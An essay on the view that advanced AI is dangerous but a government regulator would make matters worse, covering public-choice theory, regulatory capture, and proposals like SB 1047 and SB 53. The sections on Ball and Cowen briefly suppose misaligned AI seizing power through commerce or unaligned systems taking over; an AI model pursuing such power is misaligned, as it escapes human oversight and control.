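# Accepting AI Risk While Rejecting AI Regulation: The Public-Choice Case, Its Alternatives and the Replies

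## Who accepts AI risk but distrusts regulators

A few writers, mainly economists and policy analysts with free-market leanings, accept that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be dangerous but expect a government regulator to do more harm than good. Their position is unusual because most people who expect large harms from AI want government rules, and most who oppose rules expect the harms to be small.

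People who accept AI risk but distrust regulators believe that AI may do great harm and that a regulator with power over it would probably make matters worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. Unlike people who reject a regulator because they think AI is safe, they still need some other way to deal with the danger, such as lawsuits, insurance, private audits, compulsory disclosure or public money for defences.

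"AI risk" also covers several different dangers. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, separated misuse, in which people use AI for bad ends, from misalignment, in which AI acts against human interests on its own. The dangers also differ in severity. Catastrophic risks threaten very large loss of life or property, while existential risks threaten human extinction or permanent collapse. Some of the best-known holders of the position take catastrophic misuse seriously but give almost no weight to extinction caused by misaligned AI.

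### The economics behind the distrust

The usual economic case for regulation starts from the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in its price. Policy analyst Dean Ball gave an AI example in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Suppose Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time), releases a model, and a criminal uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's worth at $800 billion. If a court took the whole company, the victims would recover 16 cents on the dollar, so Anthropic has no financial reason to prevent the other 84 percent of the damage.

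The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax or a rule that makes the company take into account the harm it causes others. Public choice is the economic study of politics, and it treats officials, voters and lobbyists as people who respond to their own incentives. This raises the question of why officials would set the tax or write the rule well. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed voting and constitutions on the assumption that people pursue their own ends in politics much as they do in markets.

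Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The phrase "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs" describes this imbalance. If a rule moves $100 million from 100 million customers to ten companies, each company gains $10 million and will readily pay for lobbyists, while each customer loses only a dollar and is unlikely to object.

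George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve an organised interest, often the industry it supervises, rather than the public. Rent-seeking is spending effort to gain income through political favour rather than by producing something. Tullock pointed out in 1967 that this effort is itself a loss to society, in addition to any loss the favour causes.

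These tendencies don't settle how any given agency will behave. Distrusting government doesn't mean trusting companies either. Tabarrok concedes that private developers face large externalities of their own and that competition may push them to move too fast.

### What each writer grants

Tabarrok concedes the most about AI risk. He accepts that it includes both misuse and misalignment, and that existential risk is at stake. He gives no probability for these risks and doesn't need one, because his case rests on governments' incentives, which he thinks reward short-sightedness, military rivalry and favours to organised groups.

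Kristian Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, accepts a narrower range of risks. Stout wrote that AI is risky "of course", and so are electricity and aviation. He is concerned with the misuse of particular capabilities, above all in cyber operations and biosecurity. He therefore argues that policy should address access to those capabilities, perhaps through identity checks like those banks run on new customers, and set clear rules against specific misuse. He opposes general oversight of AI systems, partly because he expects it to slow the spread of defensive AI. His argument depends on leaving out misalignment, because checking users' identities does not address harm that a system might do without a malicious user.

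In an interview recorded in September 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He meant a system robustly better than people in all cognitive domains. In his view, such a system still couldn't do everything just by thinking hard enough, because it would need access to the physical world, and societies take years to replace their equipment.

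Ball gave low but nonzero odds to an AI that turns on humanity. He reasoned that war is expensive and destroys value, and that the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses, so an AI that wanted power would do better to create wealth. This gives more reason to expect less violence than to expect people to stay in charge, because an AI that gained power through commerce would still have it. Ball partly conceded this. He imagined AIs becoming a force in history in their own right, as "the market" is now, and said he didn't know whether to call that loss of control. He also worried about a future in which AI does nearly all the valuable thinking and most people have little left to bargain with.

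Ball rejected the view, held by some, that if a terrorist uses AI to start a pandemic, the law can simply hold the terrorist liable. He replied sarcastically that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda.

By the time of *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he described himself as sceptical of existential risk and opposed to "literally almost all AI regulation". He made an exception for state management of catastrophic risk, by which he meant only risk from human misuse. He argued that defending against large-scale death is a core reason for having a state, and that companies have little incentive to prevent losses greater than the company's own value. He also argued that the national-security agencies will step in whether or not libertarians approve, so people who fear state power should define the state's role before the agencies do. He proposed putting private institutions between the state and the developers.

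Congressman Don Beyer asked Ball why he was sceptical that AI would cause human extinction, and Ball replied on Hyperdimensional. He wrote that researchers had made more progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, than many of them would have predicted ten years earlier. He also argued that useful knowledge is scattered and guarded by its owners, which limits what any one system can know. The operator of a chip factory, for example, will insist that an AI agent keep the factory's data from rival factories. He added that the returns to intelligence are very high but not infinite. He made an exception for biology, where he found it plausible that an AI could design a weapon able to wipe out humanity.

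That doubt may have softened since. In August 2026, Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that people are "right to be concerned" about superintelligent AI outside human control, and named the concentration of power as the largest long-run risk.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is a borderline case. In a December 2022 talk, partly reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he said he could "see the case" for stopping AI if somebody had a magic wand that worked on every country at once. Without one, he thought the real choice was whether the United States or China came first. He was also pessimistic about technical remedies, saying that success with 97 percent of powerful systems would be phenomenal but the other 3 percent could still take over.

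Yet in an interview from before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. His essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) comes closest to reconciling the two. He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", with every specific scenario, including extinction, a distant possibility. But even if each scenario is unlikely, disaster by one route or another may not be, and ignorance of the future does not justify a low estimate. Cowen did not dismiss the danger, however. He supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, a grant programme.

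Tyler Cowen belongs on the list because he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whichever party runs it. He takes this position in *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He also expects a government with no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants limited, lasting interference that does some good for safety and gives officials some control. According to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), in October 2026 he favoured light regulation for now because he thought later rules might prove excessive.

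### Employers and interests

Two of these writers have ties to companies that any AI regulator would oversee. Ball was the main staff writer on the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025 and then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. On July 6, 2026, he joined OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. *That Untravell'd World*, his announcement in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes his team's work as shaping policy on frontier AI, including proposals for legislation. He wrote that OpenAI has no right to approve or edit what he publishes in the newsletter, but that he may have to stay silent on lawsuits and unreleased products. He had been thinking about joining a developer for a few months before the announcement in June, so he may already have been considering it when he wrote *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

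Cowen directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, a June 2026 article opposing a federal order that restricted an Anthropic model.

Neither tie refutes an argument. But public choice theory implies that readers should check whether a writer's employer would gain from the proposed policy, and it would be odd to check this for civil servants but not for their critics.

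### People who share only half the position

Ball complained in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that libertarians have mostly denied that catastrophic risks exist. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, took this view in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

The economist John Cochrane is a subtler case. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who says he is somewhat more worried, reprinted the conclusion of a Cochrane essay in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. Cochrane agrees there that AI is "not perfectly safe" and will have unforeseen effects, but he argues against regulation because officials cannot manage what nobody can foresee. He expects competition, the rule of law and civil society to find and fix problems as they occur. Tabarrok could have made much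 of this argument, but the two differ on how bad the worst case could be. Cochrane ends by advising readers to relax, and his plan is sound for harms that a society survives and learns from.

Other writers also distrust regulators but still want government action. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz dismissed an article against AI rules by the head of the libertarian Cato Institute as a collection of stock arguments, though he granted that those arguments have merit in most other contexts. A commenter on a forum post, *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, agreed with Cochrane that regulation would probably work badly, but favoured an international pause on AI development because a pause demands less technical competence from governments. If officials handle detail badly, that could justify either giving them less power or giving them a simple rule that needs no detail.

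According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, Ball has also drawn criticism from former allies who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They called him a turncoat after he co-wrote a newspaper article in favour of "appropriate guardrails".

### How to compare the options

Economists have long criticized arguments that compare a real market with an ideal government, which Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana" approach in 1969. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of comparing a real agency with an ideal court or insurer. Someone who worries about both AI and regulators has to compare imperfect governments with imperfect markets, one instrument at a time.

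A little notation helps. Let *H* be the harm to expect from AI without a given instrument. Let *r* be the share of that harm which the instrument would remove in the hands of the officials, judges or auditors who would really run it. Let *C* be everything the instrument costs, including good products that never appear and money that companies spend on lobbying. The instrument is worth having if

*r* × *H* > *C*

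and the best one is whichever leaves the largest surplus.

For Cochrane, *H* is modest and *r* is close to zero, so regulation fails easily. Tabarrok makes the more radical claim that *r* may be negative for government control of AI. In that case a larger *H* makes regulation more harmful, and no evidence that AI is dangerous can justify it. Ball thinks that *r* is positive for a few narrow measures against catastrophic misuse, where *H* is enormous. Nobody can put firm numbers on these quantities, but the notation helps to sort the evidence. A demonstration that a model can help to build a pathogen raises the estimate of *H*. An agency's past record and the design of the rule both bear on *r* and *C*. Design matters because an official who must decide whether a model is safe to release needs far more knowledge, and attracts far more lobbying, than one who checks whether a company has published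 a document.

*H* also depends on what would happen without a statute. Ball and Cowen both expect the state to intervene in any case. If they are right, *H* shouldn't be measured in a world where government leaves AI alone, because officials would still act through whatever powers they already have.

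## The argument from government incentives, step by step

Tabarrok's claim that government control would make AI more dangerous, so that *r* is negative, rests on what officials stand to gain and lose. Tabarrok published the argument in April 2024 and posted it to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many people worry about AI. Most of those who replied accepted the danger and disputed the politics. The reasoning runs:

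1. Most of the cost of an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one government's borders and after its current officials have left office, so officials will largely ignore it.
2. Officials do gain from military AI, from AI tools for policing and propaganda, and from protecting well-organised groups such as copyright holders and drivers' unions.
3. Regulation will therefore spare the most dangerous uses of AI and burden the useful ones.
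4. Other people will redirect whatever influence safety advocates win, and good intentions will end in bad rules.

Tabarrok concludes that someone who fears AI shouldn't want governments to have more influence over it.

### Victims who don't vote

Tabarrok cites public debt and climate change as evidence that officials neglect foreigners and future generations. Governments borrow trillions that later taxpayers must repay, and they subsidise fossil fuels instead of taxing carbon.

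If AI killed everyone, the dead would include about 340 million Americans, though they would be only about 4 percent of the total. Federal agencies commonly value one life saved at $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. At $10 million per life, a measure that cut the chance of this catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without giving great weight to the distant future.

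Cost-benefit analysis can show what a government should spend money on, but it doesn't predict what the government will do. If prevention is worth far more than it costs and governments still neglect it, Tabarrok could count that as a successful prediction. But then the neglect has some cause other than the victims being foreign or unborn, and advocates don't need to make officials altruistic. Seth Herd, a commenter on LessWrong, suggested that the cause was ignorance. Herd thought that very few people in government understood the argument about extinction, and that some would change their minds for the sake of their own children and grandchildren.

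Governments have sometimes dealt with slow, worldwide harms. One commenter, tlevin, cited the ban on CFCs, which thin the ozone layer, as a regulation that worked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the 1987 Montreal agreement on ozone with the Kyoto climate treaty in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American officials expected the ozone agreement to benefit Americans by far more than it cost them, but did not expect this of Kyoto. The need for other countries to cooperate seems to hinder regulation most when a country would lose more than it gained by taking part. A measure against AI catastrophe resembles the ozone agreement if it protects the country that adopts it, and the climate treaty if a rival abroad can undo it.

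The point about electoral terms depends on when officials expect dangerous AI. An official who expects it in 30 years can leave it to a successor, but one who expects it in three may still be in office when it arrives.

### The farmer who sells the land

Officials may think only as far as the next election, but a LessWrong commenter called cousin_it objected that Tabarrok would entrust existential risk to firms, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms are better than governments at taking the future into account, and gave the example of a retiring farmer. The farmer won't work the land again but still has a reason to preserve the soil in the last season, because buyers pay for future harvests and ruined soil would lower the price of the farm.

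Suppose that exhausting the soil would earn a farmer an extra $20,000 this year but cost later owners $5,000 every year after that. At 5 percent interest, a permanent loss of $5,000 a year is equivalent to losing $5,000 ÷ 0.05 = $100,000 today. Buyers who test the soil will offer $100,000 less, so the farmer does better by looking after the soil. A legislator in a final term has no comparable asset that would lose resale value if a policy caused harm later. Cousin_it thought this argument proved too much, because representatives who followed only their own interests would obey the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless.

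The farmer takes care of the soil because the farmer owns it. But if pesticide from the farm drains into a neighbour's well, the neighbour's loss won't lower the price of the farm unless a court makes the farmer pay, and a court can collect no more than the farmer has. Ball makes the same point about AI developers in Hyperdimensional, using the example of a cyberattack that costs more than Anthropic is worth.

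Extinction leaves no buyer and no court at all. Take a company whose shares are worth *V*. It can race ahead, which would raise its value by a fraction *g* if all goes well but carries a probability *q* of killing everyone. An investor who looks only at expected wealth will want the company to race whenever

(1 − *q*)(1 + *g*)*V* > *V*

With *q* at 10 percent and *g* at 20 percent, the left side is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times *V*. The investor gains 8 percent on average by accepting a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The calculation counts extinction only as the loss of the company, leaving out eight billion deaths. Share prices also wouldn't give much warning of extinction, because a trader who bet on it could never collect.

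Investors would die too, and many would care about that more than about their shares. But that is the same motive Herd hoped for in officials, and it doesn't depend on asset prices. The farmer example therefore supports trusting firms with long-term risks to their own property, but not with risks to everyone's lives. For those risks, a government at least answers to citizens who own no shares.

### Soldiers and civilians

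Tabarrok predicts that rules for private developers won't stop governments from racing to put AI into their armed forces. He points out that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly and still built nuclear arsenals, while the civilian industry stagnated. On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers replied that regulating private companies and funding military AI are separate choices. A government could leave OpenAI alone and spend heavily on military AI, or restrict OpenAI and spend nothing, so fear of the military isn't a reason to leave private companies unregulated. Mathers added that private companies do much of the basic science, so a rule that slowed them would also slow military AI, even if officials didn't want that.

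The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 tested this reply. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or for decisions to kill made without a human. When Anthropic refused to drop those terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with both the government and other firms. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), who had spent years calling for more oversight, answered much as Mathers had. Someone who wants a fire chief to have the power to close streets isn't a hypocrite for objecting when the chief closes them to collect bribes.

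Mathers was right that military AI draws on commercial work, since the Pentagon was using a commercial model. But the dispute also showed a weakness in his reply. Congress can write separate laws for civilian developers and military purchasing, but the same president directs the officials who carry out both, and those officials used their power over a company against two of its safeguards. Tabarrok's prediction is therefore strongest for a regulator that takes orders from the government's biggest users of AI.

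His other prediction is that rules will burden useful work, and *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short stories to describe several ways this could happen. In one, a law that Congress passed before the newest technique existed requires a developer's safety team to fix a model that has trouble recognising people with facial tattoos. An employee wants to investigate what else the model can do, but her manager tells her to work on the legal requirement or lose her job. In another story, officials refuse computing power to a group that studies how models work inside, while they approve large requests from Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The approval forms suit those companies, which have dealt with the government for years.

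These invented stories show that regulation could fail in the way Tabarrok expects even if no official is corrupt. An outdated checklist, or a form designed for the companies that officials already know, is enough. But the stories are not evidence of how often this happens. Both failures also require an agency that approves models or rations computing power, and many proposed rules would not create one.

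### When others borrow the fear

Safety advocates try to change officials' incentives, so advocacy isn't necessarily futile just because those incentives are bad now. Tabarrok answers that even successful advocates lose control of what they start. One of his examples is a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Tabarrok also cites the environmental movement of the 1970s, which led to a law on environmental review that he says now delays clean energy.

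Mjreard, another commenter on the forum, thought that Tabarrok had compared the wrong things. Mjreard argued that even if energy policy as a whole turned out badly, the people who persuaded Germany to invest in solar power in the early 2000s did a great deal of good, and they didn't have to support restrictions on nuclear power to do it. Without them, Germany would have had the same bad policies and no investment in solar. Mjreard saw people who work on AI policy as an organised interest group competing with more selfish ones, and thought those other groups would write the rules if the AI policy people stayed out.

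Tabarrok called this fair, but said that most advocacy still relies on fear of AI, which other people can use to promote bad policies. The German example also supports his argument a little. He expects governments to ignore benefits to foreigners and later generations, and much of the benefit of cheaper solar panels went to them, but German manufacturers and owners of solar panels gained immediately. Advocates may do best when a well-organised group at home wants the same thing.

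Such alliances can form around AI safety too. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the union's letter to the governor read as if the actors mainly feared that AI would copy their voices and take their jobs, though a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. The union lent its influence to the bill without shifting its focus from catastrophes to voices, but the governor vetoed it.

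Advocacy is worthwhile if the good provisions it adds outweigh the bad rules it makes more likely. Tabarrok gives a reason to expect some bad rules, but he doesn't estimate how many.

### Government control as a danger in itself

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, was frustrated that the post didn't engage with the main argument for regulation. He said supporters of regulation know that it often goes wrong, but want to try it because they think worlds that don't regulate advanced AI are "even more doomed". He compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He favoured only a few targeted rules, beginning with public reports on what companies' internal systems can do. He also considered regulatory capture so likely that he had wondered whether his own work was helping.

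Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a stronger claim than Tabarrok's. He thought the regulation favoured by the most pessimistic people had a significant chance of itself causing an existential catastrophe. It might lead to totalitarianism or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at alignment. He therefore doubted that people who put the chance of doom at 10 percent were still natural allies of people who put it above 80 percent.

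The two groups might agree about what a law would do and still disagree about whether to pass it. To take made-up numbers, suppose a law would remove a quarter of the existing risk and add 5 percentage points of new risk from tyranny or government incompetence. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80 percent expects the law to lower the total to 80 − 20 + 5 = 65 percent. Someone who puts it at 10 percent expects the law to raise the total to 10 − 2.5 + 5 = 12.5 percent. Matthew Barnett added that about 0.7 percent of people die each year, so if advanced AI would save those lives, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today.

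Kokotajlo argued that regulation has to be tried because the alternative is worse. Ngo replied by quoting the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, who said that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. Garrabrant reasoned that if they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so the best hope is that they are wrong, and in that case nobody wants them to have taken large unilateral gambles.

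This is good advice for someone with a desperate secret plan, but it fits legislation less well because a law has to win votes from many people who don't share the sponsor's fears. It also assumes that nothing can help if the pessimists are right, while Kokotajlo argues that the right rules might. A company that trains a more powerful system than anyone has built before is also taking a gamble, and it does so without a vote. Kokotajlo asked Ngo which regulations pessimists were seriously proposing that carried a significant chance of catastrophe, and Ngo didn't name one in the thread.

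The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since offered an answer in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that a law built on them would hand a would-be despot a "fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Patel accepted that safety measures slow a company down and are pointless unless its rivals adopt them too, and that some regulation is inevitable. But he said he didn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a future government to control society through AI.

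Yet much of the tyranny that Patel fears requires no AI regulator. He estimated that an AI could watch all 100 million surveillance cameras in America, at one frame every ten seconds, for about $30 billion a year, and he expected the price to fall tenfold each year. If the leading companies refused to help, the government could soon use a freely available model. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic under two laws, from 1950 and 2018, neither written for AI companies. Patel therefore wants laws that ban specific destructive uses of AI and limit what the government itself may do with it. Wei Dai, a commenter who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, supported slowing AI development partly because advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely.

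Ngo's worry about alignment applies more narrowly, to cases where a government takes over the building of advanced AI or chooses the technical methods that companies must use. Requiring companies to report tests to the public leaves alignment work with them. Ngo's argument is therefore a strong objection to a national or international AI project, such as the single United Nations project that Kokotajlo described as his most ambitious proposal, but only a weak objection to his more modest one.

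### Libertarian arguments for regulation

Libertarians usually accept that force is justified to stop one person from violating another's rights. A developer that exposes people to a serious risk of death without their consent arguably violates their rights, as a reckless gunman would, so a law against doing this is a form of defence. On this view, the developer was never entitled to the freedom that the law removes.

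Almost everything people do puts someone at risk. Robert Nozick, the philosopher best known for defending a minimal state, struggled with this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If every small risk to others violated their rights, nobody could drive a car, but if no risk did, people could play Russian roulette with strangers' heads. Nozick thought a society could forbid some risky acts, provided it compensated people whom the ban put at a disadvantage. For AI, much then depends on how large the risk is, so Cochrane could accept the whole principle and still see no case for a law.

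Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about human extinction from AI, grew up reading libertarian books. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that the level of government that handles a risk should depend on who is in danger. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, it is their own business. If it can kill bystanders, cities or countries may set different rules and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments need a treaty. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in the last group and wants an international ban on building it.

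He admits that a ban depends on force, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. A taxpayer who knows the rules can pay and be left alone. By that standard, a precise limit that a company can measure for itself is better than a power to stop whatever officials consider dangerous. Patel would let governments do far less than Yudkowsky would, but he objects to vague terms for much the same reason.

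Mowshowitz usually doubts regulation but makes an exception for AI because he thinks creating minds more capable than our own is inherently dangerous. He is sometimes cited as an example of the libertarian case for regulation, but his reason is a claim about *H* rather than consent. In the same newsletter, he doubted that the American government would respect limits on its power to seize AI companies, given how it had treated the chipmaker Intel. Ball's plan to define the state's role early works only if the government keeps to the definition.

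None of these arguments shows that officials would regulate AI well. People may have a right to be protected from a reckless developer, but the officials assigned to protect them could still make things worse. The argument from rights answers people who think AI regulation is unjust, while Tabarrok's objection is that regulation won't work.

### A presumption, and what could overturn it

In the same forum thread, tlevin, a former libertarian, accepted that governments won't regulate AI well by default. But Tabarrok's title implies the stronger claim that campaigning for a specific rule does more harm than good. To show this, Tabarrok would need evidence that AI rules will resemble the environmental-review law more than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol, both of which tlevin counted as successes.

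This leaves a presumption against new government powers over AI, which evidence about a particular rule can overturn. Suppose someone judges that one in three comparable regulations has done more good than harm, so the odds that a new one will do so are 1 to 2. Suppose also that the proposed rule leaves officials little discretion, and that this feature has been four times as common among the successes as among the failures. The odds of success rise to 4 to 2. Real figures would be hard to find, but a sceptic who can't say what evidence would change the odds no longer holds a presumption.

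Ball has judged proposals one at a time. According to Wiblin, Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53, its narrower successor, in 2025. In the meantime, he had been impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This evidence that AI had become more capable could change Ball's mind because he already believed that a narrow law might help. Someone who shares Tabarrok's view of government would also need to know who would enforce SB 53 and what they would gain by enforcing it badly.

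## How to check whether a regulator would be captured

People often call an agency captured because an industry did well under it. That is weak evidence, since almost any rule leaves some companies better off than others. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for three things before anyone makes the charge:

1. A statement of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be mistaken.
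2. A shift of policy away from that interest and toward a special interest.
3. Evidence that the special interest sought the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Proof of a motive is not enough to satisfy the third part. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured one of the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party, and no evidence of what the commission later did. George Stigler's method was even looser, because he deduced a law's purpose from its effects. Every regulation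 redistributes income, as the economist Roger Noll noted, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

The first part of the test is the hardest to apply. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 different goals. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, has suggested taking the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency with a clear mandate. If the law tells officials to prevent mass-casualty attacks and they spend their time on school software, the departure is obvious. Carpenter's approach works badly if an interest group wrote the statute. According to *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture and failed, because the usual definition contains a value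 judgement. Two careful people can therefore apply the test and reach different conclusions, though they will know what they disagree about.

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still gains from the regulation, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose a rule would remove 30 percent of a $100 billion harm at a cost of $10 billion, for a net gain of $20 billion. If lobbyists halve its effect, the net gain falls to $5 billion, so the capture is weak and repeal would leave the public worse off. If they also add provisions that keep out competitors and raise the cost to $20 billion, the public loses $5 billion and the capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the case studies in their book partly support this. Someone who rejects an AI regulator because of capture therefore has to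 expect strong capture.

### Capture through expertise

Campaign donations and the promise of a job are the familiar routes to influence. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts more weight on a route that need not involve corruption. Regulators find it hard not to defer to developers, who know far more than they do about what the models can do and how to test them. After years of meetings, officials may come to share the industry's assumptions without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

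The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed saw AI policy in much the same way. Wei and colleagues spoke with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the expert named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and industry influence on academic research in 10, but donations and gifts in only four. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

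Governments could hire their own experts, but von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists whom private companies pay more. Governments depend on industry even more when they act in haste. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes lawmakers who rush to protect the public, recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. Some companies also help to pay for technical staff in government. The same former staffer thought that technical knowledge made congressional offices less likely to favour the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may spread the industry's views, or they may simply recognise unworkable rules.

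If companies captured officials by overwhelming them with technical evidence, that evidence should appear in public comments on proposed rules. To look for it, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded very short comments and mass mailings, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

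Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. But they didn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. They found that just 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of the citations that commenters made to their own work. Thirteen of these were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities, so officials who worry about self-serving evidence can't look only at industry.

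### Leading labs

Suppose a licence costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A leading lab could therefore favour a rule that costs it money, so long as the rule hurts its rivals more. When Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, critics suspected this motive, and some make the same charge against mandatory audits.

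Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the bans because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* finds this alliance in AI regulation but doesn't name the bootleggers. Finding such an alliance doesn't refute the case for regulation, since the Baptists may be right about the harm.

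There is little evidence that AI companies behave like bootleggers. Ball, who distrusts a central regulator, writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Only three of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers had no commercial position to protect yet, which is no longer true. Another thought nobody needs a legal barrier when one training run costs billions of dollars. That is a good argument about rivals who start from scratch, but a weaker one about companies that build on models anyone can download, so a sceptic should look most closely at rules that would restrict those models.

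### Professions

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball worried more about groups outside the AI industry. He wrote it while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, and asked the reader to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, which an early version of the bill would have created to guard against catastrophes.

If AI models are causing disasters, the FBI and the state's attorney general will step in. If they aren't, the Division's staff file safety certificates from companies and wonder how to justify its budget. Meanwhile, some parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and others choose private schools that use it to cut fees. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions, among the most powerful groups in the state, treat this as an emergency. The AI tutors run on the same general-purpose models that the Division oversees.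 Legislators start asking whether the tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum and what they would tell a child who wanted to make a bomb.

The Division has no authority over schools, but it has the expertise and needs the legislators' goodwill. So its staff go back to the certificates on file and ask whether the company really gave reasonable assurance that its model was safe. They send a stern letter, then demand internal records, and perhaps a lawsuit follows. The legislature rewards them with more staff and wider powers. They could also reach educational products by lowering the threshold at which a modified version of a large model falls under the law.

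This story is a good account of how capture could happen because nobody takes a bribe and each step would look reasonable to the person taking it. But it is no better as evidence than Olney's letter. To show capture in a real agency, a critic would need enforcement cases that mostly target products competing with schools rather than dangerous ones, and correspondence in which the unions or their allies asked for those cases.

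The story also depends on a vague standard and a threshold that officials can move at will. In August 2024 the legislature dropped the Division, gave some of its work to a board inside an existing agency, and exempted models modified for less than $10 million. Those changes would have removed the easiest way for regulation to reach the AI tutors, although the board would still have had some power over thresholds.

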